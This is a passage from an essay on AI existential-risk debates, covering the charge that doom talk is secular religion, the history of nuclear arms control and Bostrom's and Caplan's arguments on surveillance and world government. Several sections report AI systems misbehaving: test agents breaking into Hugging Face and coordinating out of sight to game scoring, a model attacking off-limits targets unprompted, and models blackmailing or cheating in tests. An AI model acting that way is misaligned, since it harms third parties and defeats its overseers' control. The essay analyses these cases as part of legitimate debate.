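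Critics on the left say that frightening talk about AI helps the companies that sell it. They argue that a product that might destroy the world sounds extraordinarily powerful, which encourages investors to buy a share of it and governments to consult the few people who seem able to control it. They also say the public hears less about what AI already does to workers and the environment. Psychologists have since tested in experiments whether such warnings distract people from present harms.

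Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue this in *The AI Con* (2025), with the motto "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster". In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, Russell Johnson, who teaches religious studies at the University of Chicago, explains that Bender and Hanna think some people who sign public warnings are sincere and others, such as Musk and Altman, are hyping their own ventures. The science writer Adam Becker says that even sincere prophets of doom serve the same interests as people who think superintelligence will solve everything. Johnson also cites a commercial in which Amazon, evidently not expecting to put customers off, has the actor Chris Hemsworth imagine its Alexa+ assistant killing him in several ways.

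Johnson also compares people who build AI to religious believers who take comfort in predictions of the end. These believers see the predictions as evidence of God's power and believe they are on God's side. He thinks predictions of extinction can comfort AI builders in a similar way, by convincing them that the technology matters and that they should be the ones to control it.

The argument about motive applies to some speakers but not others. An executive who warns of extinction while raising money deserves suspicion. But Coxon gave up his job, and Yudkowsky is unlikely to be promoting an enterprise he wants governments to shut down. Becker's argument about effects avoids this difficulty, because even a sincere warning can help the industry. Altman's remark about Yudkowsky is good evidence that this has happened, since Yudkowsky, who now wants to prevent superintelligence, helped inspire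 a company that is trying to build it. It is harder to know whether warnings still attract more investment than they deter.

Coxon's resignation revived the argument in the autumn of 2026. Prospect says boosters and doomers alike proclaim the technology's "awesome power", and quotes Bender's complaint about how journalists decide who counts as an expert. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* calls it bizarre that one industry describes AI as essential, inevitable and possibly fatal within a few years. It points out that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are everywhere among both the developers of AI and the people warning about it.

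Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, tested a scholarly version of this criticism by reading 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found bold claims with little support, and many papers that defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or other human qualities. Few papers discussed the companies, infrastructure and politics that any such AI would depend on. These are faults in the arguments themselves, so they are stronger grounds for criticism than a resemblance to the Book of Revelation. But the journal search dates from September 2024, and the three researchers acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. They also say that Thiel and Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy, which is strange because both men have spent years attacking the people who warn about it.

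Andreessen partly agrees with Bender and Hanna but draws a different conclusion. His essay has a section called "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI" (Andreessen 2023), named after two groups who gained from the American ban on alcohol, the believers who wanted it and the smugglers who got rich from it. He thinks large AI companies are like the smugglers because they encourage fear so that the government will protect them from smaller competitors. He concludes that the government should leave developers alone. Bender and Hanna want the public to ignore both utopia and doom and look at who holds power now, starting with the companies that Andreessen wants the government to leave alone.

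## Whether resemblance to religion counts against a warning

Most people who study existential risk answer the charge of secular religion by arguing that a warning about AI should be judged by the process it describes and the evidence for that process, whatever older story it resembles. Two warnings could both match all six stages of Thelot's story, even if one were right and the other wrong.

That is correct, but most people can't check the technical argument themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust those who say they have. It is reasonable for them to ask why those people believe the warning, and the resemblance to religion might be a reason to trust them somewhat less.

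### The risk researchers' own case

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies make AI. Engineers adjust a huge set of numbers until a system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Soares, describes such systems as "grown" rather than "crafted". A system that behaves well in training may have acquired a different goal from the intended one, which happened to produce good behaviour there. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes their book as saying that the resulting preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". They argue that once such a system became more powerful than humanity, it would pursue its goal and kill everyone as a side effect. Engineers would therefore have to get its goals right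 while it was still too weak to resist them, because a later failure would kill them before they could learn from it.

Many researchers accept much of this but give far lower odds. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) cites the safety researcher Rohin Shah, who thought in 2019 that there was a 90 percent chance of things going well by default. Shah expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they could kill everyone, and people to learn from those failures. Other researchers doubt there would be a sudden takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) discusses scenarios in which companies and governments gradually hand over work and decisions until people have little influence over their own institutions.

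In 2026 the two sides gained real incidents to argue about. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports a similar disclosure by Anthropic, which had misconfigured some of its tests.

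Someone who shares Yudkowsky's fears can point out that the agents attacked a real company because doing so helped them with a task, and that they cooperated to do it. A sceptic can reply that OpenAI was testing their ability to hack, that its barriers were poor, and that people discovered the attack and stepped in. Settling this disagreement takes logs and further experiments, and the history of religion doesn't help either side.

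In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break down opinions on the Lex Fridman podcast, a technology interview show, into the premises behind them. On extinction risk, opposing guests mostly disagreed about forecasts and causation, and rarely about current facts. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the danger overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody could control a superintelligence permanently, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Other people can check the premises the guests stated, but the study can't rule out a religious need behind them, because it covers only one podcast and analyzes what guests said rather than why they believe it.

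### When the origin of a belief matters

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began as a "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis. In 1965 radio astronomers reported faint radiation arriving from every direction, which this kind of theory could explain more easily than its main rival could. After that, the resemblance to Genesis was no longer a reason to doubt the theory.

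A belief's origins do matter when they show that people would hold it whether or not it was true. If a smoke alarm goes off every evening at six, hearing it at six gives the householder no reason to think a fire is more or less likely than before.

If a critic showed that a group of researchers would have feared AI whatever the evidence, because they needed an apocalypse to believe in, their fear would no longer give anyone else a reason to worry. The critic would still need a separate argument that AI is safe. If that need only made the researchers somewhat readier to worry, their fear would still be evidence of danger, but weaker evidence.

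In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, the philosopher Levy takes seriously the possibility that people may find real predictions of doom more attractive than they should, because they enjoy stories about the end. He suggests looking at the evidence people cite and at whether they act on what they claim to believe. In an international Ipsos poll taken in May 2012, 8 percent of people named that December, when the Mayan calendar reset, as the date of the apocalypse, but hardly any of them seem to have taken out large loans that they expected never to repay. Levy sees climate scientists quite differently. They hold their evidence to a very high standard, partly because well-funded sceptics go over it, and some have decided not to have children. He thinks it is too soon to say whether the experts who predict an AI catastrophe are more like the climate scientists or the people who named December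 2012.

Levy's check on behaviour mostly measures sincerity, though. Coxon evidently meant what he said when he left Anthropic, but that doesn't bear on whether he was right. The check on evidence is more useful. It also matters whether the experts reached their views independently. People who are already worried about AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so agreement among a hundred of them counts for less than agreement among a hundred people who started out undecided.

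Risk researchers can also commit a version of the genetic fallacy. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy classify sceptical arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes from the start that the sceptics are mistaken. They also answer many of the arguments on their merits, but sorting opponents this way is not much better than sorting them by the religion they resemble.

### How much the resemblance could count

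Some critics argue from the record of apocalyptic predictions rather than from anyone's psychology. Such predictions have nearly always been false, they say, so a warning that looks apocalyptic is probably false too. This is a reference-class argument, one that bases the probability of an event on how often similar events have happened. The argument has some merit, and a simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much.

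All the numbers here are invented. Suppose 10 percent of serious warnings are true. Suppose also that apocalyptic features, such as a final crisis and a small group who understand it, appear in 60 percent of true warnings and 90 percent of false ones. Out of 1,000 warnings, the totals would be:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| With apocalyptic features | 60 | 810 |
| Without them | 40 | 90 |

Of the 870 warnings with these features, 60 are true. Learning that a warning has them should therefore lower its estimated chance of being true from 10 percent to about 7 percent (60/870), which is still high enough to take the warning seriously.

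The result depends entirely on how common the features are among true warnings compared with false ones. If 90 percent of true warnings also had them, 90 of the 900 warnings with the features would be true, and the chance that such a warning was true would stay at 10 percent. The features would then be very common among false warnings, as the critics claim, but would give no information about whether a warning was true. If 90 percent of true warnings and 60 percent of false ones had the features, the chance would rise to about 14 percent. This could be the case, since a person who honestly describes a huge danger is likely to sound apocalyptic.

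The features would have to be eleven times as common among false warnings as among true ones to bring the chance that a warning is true down to 1 percent. Anyone who dismisses a warning because it sounds religious is assuming a difference about that large, and none of the critics discussed so far has measured one.

Researchers could try to measure whether warnings that resemble religious prophecy are wrong more often than others. They would need to collect warnings from old newspapers, journals and parliamentary debates without knowing how each one turned out. One group could then rate the apocalyptic features, using a definition fixed in advance, while another group worked out what had happened. Choosing warnings from memory would bias the sample, because people remember the funny failures and soon come to see the warnings that came true as ordinary history. Even a careful study would have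 trouble judging warnings that led people to prevent the disaster.

Anyone using such a reference class would also have to decide which warnings belong in it. *Multitudinous outside views* illustrates the difficulty with a forecast of how long a dictator will last. The forecaster could compare him with all dictators, with those of small countries, or with those of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Qaddafi was killed after giving up his nuclear programme. The last group has only one member. Each choice assumes something about what keeps dictators in power, so the forecaster needs a theory before counting anything. Likewise, a warning about AI belongs with religious prophecies if fear of the end produces it, and with engineers' warnings about untested machines if technical evidence does. Critics wanted to use the reference class to determine which of these explanations is right, but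 they have to answer that question before they can choose the class.

### The record of failed predictions

Palladium lists nuclear war, pollution, resource depletion, overpopulation and global warming as technological apocalypses that people expected but that have not destroyed civilisation. The magazine concludes that people look for such apocalypses much more often than one occurs.

The list combines very different cases. Global warming is still going on. Nobody has fought a large nuclear war, so the warning about what one would do remains untested. An engineer who says that a bridge will collapse under a forty-tonne lorry hasn't been proved wrong if no such lorry ever crosses it. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a conditional warning of the same sort.

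If a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be left to record it. Historians would therefore find only failed predictions, whether extinction had always been very unlikely or had been fairly likely and people had been lucky. This makes the unbroken run of failures much weaker evidence of safety than it first appears, but it doesn't make any particular warning more likely to be true.

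People survive disasters smaller than extinction, so they can check whether forecasts of them came true. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb* in 1968 and said that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come". The famines he predicted did not happen. World population doubled, but agricultural efficiency tripled. Ehrlich's argument failed at an identifiable step, his assumption that the food supply would fall behind. To show that Yudkowsky is making the same sort of mistake, a critic would have to find a step that fails in Yudkowsky's argument, because Ehrlich's errors about food have no bearing on it. The critic could do this, for instance, by showing that training reliably gives AI systems the goals their makers intend.

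Levy adds that relatively few experts found Ehrlich convincing. He also points out that most papers published in the 1970s predicted warming, not the new ice age that sceptics like to say scientists predicted.

Other warnings came true. In 2002 the New Orleans *Times-Picayune* ran a series explaining how a strong hurricane could flood the city, and in 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded it. In *The doomers were right*, algon33 challenges the popular belief that people who feared new technology were always wrong, whether they feared television, coffee shops or machines that would put textile workers out of work. Power looms did destroy the livelihood of handloom weavers, even though the country as a whole grew richer, so the textile example supports that belief only if the warning is judged by what happened to the country rather than to the weavers.

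False alarms may also make people less willing to listen to the next warning, but their reluctance doesn't show that the warning is wrong.

### James Hughes on the field's own biases

Risk researchers published an early criticism of their own habits of thought in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), an academic collection about dangers such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. It was a chapter on millennial thinking by James Hughes, a sociologist who had run the World Transhumanist Association and so was writing about people he knew. He made the same case that year in a talk at Oxford, *Avoiding millennialist cognitive biases*.

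Hughes thinks that anyone who considers the end of the world, or its perfection, is liable to four errors. Some people become too hopeful and others too gloomy. Fatalists decide that nothing anyone does will matter. Messianists believe that one person, group or project has a unique role in saving everyone. He argues that all four errors tend to make people underrate ordinary politics, such as persuading the public and changing the law.

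One of Hughes's examples concerns Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Kurzweil expected technology to bring something like paradise. Joy thought it might kill everyone, and in 2000 he called on scientists to voluntarily give up some kinds of research. Hughes noticed that they agreed about which technologies were coming and roughly when, and disagreed only about the outcome. In 2005 they jointly condemned the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome, which they saw as a recipe for a weapon. A year later, a team at the US National Institutes of Health had used the genome to develop a vaccine. This doesn't prove that publication was wise, since the danger of misuse remained, but both men had given little weight to the possible benefit.

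Hughes didn't want people to stop being alarmed, and he counts the Year 2000 problem as a case where apocalyptic anxiety did some good. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that many old computers stored the year as two digits and would mistake 2000 for 1900. Some Christians took the problem as a sign of the end times, and some secular people bought generators and guns. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Many analysts thought the repairs had prevented serious failures, though whether they were worth the cost remained controversial. A historian who checked only whether the disaster happened would count the warning as a false alarm, even if the repairs had prevented the disaster.

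He also thought governments could have too little fear. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration concentrated on bioterrorism, although Hughes considered natural pandemics likelier and deadlier. In 2008, about eleven years before the Covid pandemic began, he wondered whether there had not yet been enough apocalyptic anxiety about emerging plagues to make governments prepare properly.

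Hughes acknowledges limits to his method. He writes that extreme anxiety was entirely warranted during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that humanity really would be helpless against some cosmic explosions. He recommends a "historically informed cognitive therapy", in which people ask whether they have ignored facts that don't suit their mood. This can help researchers see what to re-examine, but not how far to change their estimates. His idea of millennial thinking is also very broad. It includes Maoism and the Oneida Community, a nineteenth-century religious commune that forbade monogamy, and he even calls physicists' expectation that the universe will eventually run down a sort of long-term apocalypticism. If nearly every large belief about the future has features of millennial thinking, finding them in one more belief gives little information.

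The messianic error seems the most relevant to AI companies today. A founder who believes that only his laboratory can build superintelligence safely has a reason to race ahead and to treat outside rules as an obstacle. Hughes preferred to regulate a whole field of technology without casting particular firms or scientists as heroes or villains. He warned that people who divide the world into friends and enemies of the great event lose potential allies and may turn to violence.

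Later criticism has focused more on who makes the judgements. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp ask scholars of existential risk to state their moral and empirical assumptions openly, adopt newer methods from other fields of risk assessment, and give more people a say. If scholars did this, outsiders could also tell more easily whether a forecast rests on evidence or on the forecaster's hopes.

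### Telling a risk claim from a prophecy

Four questions are more informative than asking how religious a warning sounds:

- Does it state a mechanism, with steps that other people can check?
- Does it predict anything that should happen before the disaster?
- Have its supporters said what would change their minds?
- If they set a date and it passed, did they accept the failure?

A warning can do badly on all of these questions and still be true, because they only help establish whether anyone has good grounds for believing it.

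One strength of William Miller's prediction was that anyone could check his arithmetic and his date. But the numbers in Daniel that he used could not cause Christ's return, so his calculation gave no mechanism, and it predicted little that people could test before the last day. Miller first expected Christ by March 1844, and his movement later changed the date to October. After that date also passed, he admitted his error but still thought Christ would come soon. Some of his followers decided that the date had been right and that the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody on Earth could check. The Seventh-day Adventists grew out of that group.

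Predictions of global warming rest on a mechanism that people can test in a laboratory, the absorption of heat radiation by carbon dioxide. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues also compared 17 projections of warming, published between 1970 and 2007, with later measurements and found that ten matched. Climate scientists also predicted that the upper atmosphere would cool while the surface warmed, which it has done. If it had warmed instead, as one would expect if a brighter sun were responsible, they would have had to reconsider their explanation. None of this supports the claim that climate change will wipe out humanity, which is a different prediction with a much less certain mechanism.

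The claim that AI will cause extinction comes with an explanation of how it would happen, but its record of prediction is disputed. Barnett and colleagues, who founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, call Yudkowsky and Soares's method "more theology than science". They ask what the theory predicts about weaker systems, rather than making the unreasonable demand for proof that a murderous superintelligence already exists, and say that the theory only ever explains results afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares offer six kinds of evidence for "alien" drives, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are all rare and recognisably human.

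That answer is weaker than it looks, because drives don't have to be alien to be dangerous. As a reader commented below the essay, a single human who became superintelligent might also be a disaster. The complaint about prediction is better. The Hugging Face attack, which happened after the essay appeared, fits Yudkowsky's theory, but it also fits the view of Barnett and colleagues, who already expected AI systems to game their tests. The attack therefore does little to decide between the two views.

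A more informative test is whether such behaviour becomes rarer or more common as models improve and companies try to train it away. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra attacked off-limits simulated targets without being asked in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models are too few to show a trend, but a series of such tests could show one. Shah's more moderate view can also be tested, because he expected small failures to come first and people to learn from them. Small failures have now occurred, and if the same ones keep returning in stronger models, he should become less optimistic.

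Yudkowsky hasn't tied the danger to a date. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with Horgan, he spoke of working to "an unknown deadline". He therefore has no failed date to explain, but he also can't be proved wrong by the passing of any particular year. He has changed his mind about remedies. He told Horgan that he couldn't see how any reasonable law would delay AI for long, but he now says that only law can prevent extinction. He hasn't specified a result that would make him think the danger is smaller.

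The gradual scenarios need a better account of their mechanism. Jedlička complains that they include feedback that makes things worse but almost none that makes them better. In these scenarios, citizens watch their influence disappear and put up no meaningful opposition, although people have usually opposed technologies that threatened them.

Thiel's thesis has a mechanism too, but he hasn't said what would change his mind. As he tells it, the thesis holds even though safety advocates behave well and fear of nuclear weapons hasn't produced a world state. He could make it testable by saying which powers governments would give up after a serious AI accident, to whom, and how soon. He would also have to agree to drop it if frightened governments kept those powers.

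## Whether preventing catastrophe requires a world government

The best historical evidence on whether controlling a terrible technology requires a world government comes from attempts to control atomic energy. In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the great powers began negotiating over whether to put it under an international authority. The talks failed, and over the following decades countries built a patchwork of treaties instead.

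### "One World or None"

"One World or None," the slogan that Thiel pairs with "Antichrist or Armageddon," was the title of a book and a film that American atomic scientists backed in 1946. The book cost a dollar and sold a hundred thousand copies, according to *Revisiting One World or None* (2007), a new introduction from the Federation of American Scientists, which first published the book. The National Film Preservation Foundation's notes to *One World or None* (1946) describe nine minutes of animation about atomic energy and what a bomb would do to the United States.

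Some contributors to *One World or None* meant the title literally. Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War* quotes Einstein telling an interviewer in September 1945 that the only salvation for civilization lay in "the creation of a world government". In the book he proposed a supranational army. But the contents list held by the Wellcome Collection also shows a chapter by the physicist Leo Szilard on whether an inspection system could avert an arms race. A country can admit inspectors and keep its own government, so the book discussed an option that its title left out.

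The Federation of American Scientists' 2007 introduction to *One World or None* calls the title "quaintly anachronistic" and says that nuclear dangers do not require a world government, which few people want anyway. The federation was still worried, however. It thought the world of 2007, with several wary nuclear powers, looked more like the one the book's contributors had feared than the Cold War ever did.

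### The Baruch Plan

The American government's proposal was much narrower than Einstein's, though still radical. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired a committee on the subject, and David Lilienthal led its board of consultants. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the board followed Robert Oppenheimer in recommending an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly over most of the major areas of atomic energy.

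The consultants wanted the Authority to own dangerous plants, rather than have inspectors work out what each country's uranium plants were really for. If only the Authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, anybody else caught running one would obviously be breaking the rules. The consultants left out punishments because they did not want to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union.

Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, added the punishments. He presented the plan to a United Nations commission on June 14, 1946, and insisted that no great power should be able to use its Security Council veto to protect a country that cheated. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), uses religious language. It opens with a choice "between the quick and the dead", a phrase from the King James Bible, and calls for punishing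 people who threaten "the peace and safety", nearly the same words that Thiel attributes to the Antichrist.

But the Authority would have had narrower powers than a world state. It would have managed or owned the dangerous plants, licensed the harmless ones, and held the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Baruch wanted it to interfere as little as possible with each country's economy, and his proposed change to the veto applied only to atomic matters. He also wanted plants and stockpiles spread around the world. In its limited powers, the plan resembled the world authority that several popes have asked for.

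Punishment was the hard part. Baruch said the penalties could be as serious as the nations wished, but he didn't say who would impose them on a country as strong as the Soviet Union. Other countries could have threatened war to enforce them, which would have left those countries as separate powers. Or the Authority could have commanded forces strong enough to defeat any government on Earth, and then Thiel's description would begin to fit.

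The negotiators never got as far as choosing. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal to ban nuclear weapons first and work out enforcement afterwards. The United States would not give up its bombs until controls were working. Each side's preferred order would have left the other exposed in the meantime, the Soviet Union to an American monopoly and the United States to a secret Soviet programme. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto.

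Better sequencing might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his weapons either. In November 1946 Stalin did approve an offer of permanent international inspection under the Security Council, according to documents from his archive described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On December 31 the commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

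Both governments understood the bomb, and each insisted on terms that protected its own position. That counts against Thiel's idea that fear leads to a world state, and against the hope that a frightening enough demonstration of AI will bring governments together.

### What countries built instead

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. In 1957 countries founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material into weapons. According to a history from Y-12, the nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, the agency relies on inspection, the method Acheson and Lilienthal's experts had thought unpromising. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without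 nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that fifteen or more countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them. Treaties are only part of the reason, because American and Soviet protection also made many allies less inclined to build their own, and bombs are expensive. Still, dozens of countries with the skills to build them have let foreign inspectors into their nuclear plants for half a century while keeping their own armies, courts and taxes.

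The system has serious gaps. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq signed it but ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb three years later. A right to leave is one difference between a treaty and a world state, and North Korea's departure shows how that right can weaken a treaty.

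The recognised nuclear powers did worse at limiting their own arsenals. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom points out that the two superpowers had built up to about 70,000 warheads by 1986 and that decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He cites one estimate, based on near misses, that the chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war was below 50 percent. Some prominent scholars of security think such a war was always very unlikely. Countries avoided it without a world government, but nobody knows how much of that was luck. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) partly sides with Baruch, judging that his prophecy of a world enslaved to fear "proved all too accurate".

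The treaties were also easier to enforce because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large, expensive plants that inspectors can find. Bostrom's paper is about what would happen if a weapon could be made without such rare materials.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because inventions can't be un-invented. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

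His main example starts from Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Suppose Szilard had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could try to keep this secret, but physicists elsewhere would rediscover it. Governments could also try to confiscate all the glass, but there would be too much of it. Most people would never use the weapon, but some would, out of hatred or delusion or to extort money, and a few hundred of them could ruin a few hundred cities.

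The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technology keeps developing, then at some point it will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition by three features:

- Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
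- Countries have no reliable way of solving global problems when their vital security interests conflict.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives, many of them selfish, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a halving of world economic output for more than ten years. That is far worse than either world war, but well short of extinction.

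The battery-and-glass bomb is dangerous because almost anyone could use it. Other black balls would tempt people who already have power. If nuclear submarines were easy to find and missile launches hard to detect, whichever country struck first might survive and its rival would not, so fear alone could start a war. Harm could also add up from billions of small acts, as it would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. Bostrom also allows for accidents. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave.

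He then looks for ways to make such a world stable. Halting all technology would be close to impossible, and would cause the permanent stagnation he also fears. Changing people's motives would help little against the battery-and-glass bomb, since halving the number of would-be destroyers would still leave many. Secrecy and tighter control of materials work against only some weapons. The remaining options are preventive policing, to stop individuals before they act, and global governance, to stop states.

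Bostrom describes a policing system called the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and software alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world this way would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world economic output.

### What the argument requires

The paper is more cautious than the freedom tag, which makes Bostrom sound like an advocate of total surveillance when it is quoted alone. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says he is giving a reason for stronger policing and global governance, not judging whether they would be good overall.

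Bostrom also warns that a bad ideology or an interest group could take over a world government, which might then never permit the experiments that could show people a better way to live. He says a surveillance system built for emergencies and left on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", available to anyone who gained control of it. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before such a system could operate, but leaves open whether that could work in practice. For now, he recommends partial measures, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

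The remedies also aren't always needed together. Countries tempted to strike first need an enforceable agreement with each other, and cameras in people's homes wouldn't provide one. Polluters can be caught after they pollute, because dangerous emissions take years to build up. Mass surveillance is needed only against a weapon that almost anyone could make.

Thiel infers from this paper that stopping dangerous AI means monitoring every keystroke, which assumes that AI is like the battery-and-glass bomb. Bostrom himself mentions AI among technologies that might tempt states to strike first. Training the most capable models currently takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in large data centres. Those are easier to find than glass and batteries, so a government could restrict training without watching ordinary users.

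Rules about data centres might not always be enough. As training methods improve, people can get the same performance from fewer chips, and anyone can copy a finished model once its files are public, which nobody can do with uranium. If a few people with ordinary computers could one day build a catastrophic system, regulating data centres wouldn't stop them, and Thiel's worry about keystrokes would be reasonable. Whether dangerous AI requires intrusive control therefore depends on how scarce the ingredients for building it are and how long they stay scarce.

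Bostrom sees reason to consider building the capacity to stop a black ball before one appears. Governments might have only days to act after learning of it, while treaties and monitoring systems take years to set up. But the same reasoning would justify emergency powers against dangers that never appear. The economist Robin Hanson makes a related complaint in a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He worries that unlikely disasters may lead to bad policy, much as lawyers warn that extreme cases make bad law. He also says he has yet to see a data series showing that guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking let small groups do increasing damage over time.

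Hanson's request for data is fair, but Bostrom does not predict a steady trend. A single discovery could be disastrous even if earlier inventions gave no sign of it. This makes the hypothesis hard to check in advance, yet people are being asked to make large sacrifices because of it.

### Why a world tyranny might last

The economist Bryan Caplan makes the fullest secular case for fearing world government in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in the same collection as James Hughes's chapter on millennial thinking. Caplan starts by observing that the worst regimes of the twentieth century didn't last. In highlights he posted on Econlib (2005), he recalls that Hitler's thousand-year Reich fell in under thirteen years, that Soviet killing declined sharply after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume relatively normal lives after Mao. He asks whether such regimes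 are bound to be brief or whether the world was lucky.

Germany lost a war to other countries. The Soviet and Chinese regimes softened under new leaders who no longer wanted to govern as their predecessors had. Caplan thinks the existence of freer countries made this softening more likely. A totalitarian state that cuts itself off from them falls behind in wealth and weapons. If it stays in contact, its future leaders learn how much better people live elsewhere, and some of them lose faith in the system.

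A world government would remove this dilemma, since nobody could invade it, outcompete it or show its officials an alternative. Caplan considered technologies that might deal with the rest of the problem, such as better surveillance, genetic screening for obedience, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive much longer. He concluded that "the great danger is movement in the direction of world government".

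North Korea is a difficult case for this theory. The Kim family has twice handed power from father to son, next door to a rich and free country, without giving up total control. Caplan could reply that the regime did so by sealing the country off, which left it poor and backward, as he would predict. But the regime has survived, so outside examples may restrain a tyranny less than he thinks. Herb Kahler, a reader commenting on the Econlib post, raised another objection, that dictators use foreign enemies to justify emergency powers, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. That might make a world tyranny less likely to begin, but it would help little after one had taken power.

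Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He repeated the figure on Econlib (2008) and admitted that it involved guesswork. In the chapter, he lowers the chance to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 percent if only one country remains. These are one man's guesses, but they imply that nearly all of the danger comes from the disappearance of rival states, so a law or treaty that leaves those states in place should worry him far less.

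Later writers have asked how advanced AI would affect Caplan's argument. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could hold an institution to the same goals for an extremely long time. Software doesn't age, and people can keep many identical copies of it and check each for changes, so a regime run largely by AI might never face a succession.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how such a regime might begin. Every dictator so far has needed soldiers, police and clerks who could refuse an order, and AI systems might replace them. Someone could also build secret loyalties into an AI system that other people then trusted. The head of a company or country could attempt this even if no global safety agency existed. Restrictions on AI might therefore raise or lower the risk of tyranny, depending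 on who holds the powers they create and whether they stop anyone from gaining exclusive access to the most capable systems.

The subject has even reached careers advice, in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, which cites Caplan's chapter.

### What people are asking for now

The most prominent current laws and proposals differ a great deal in how much power they would create.

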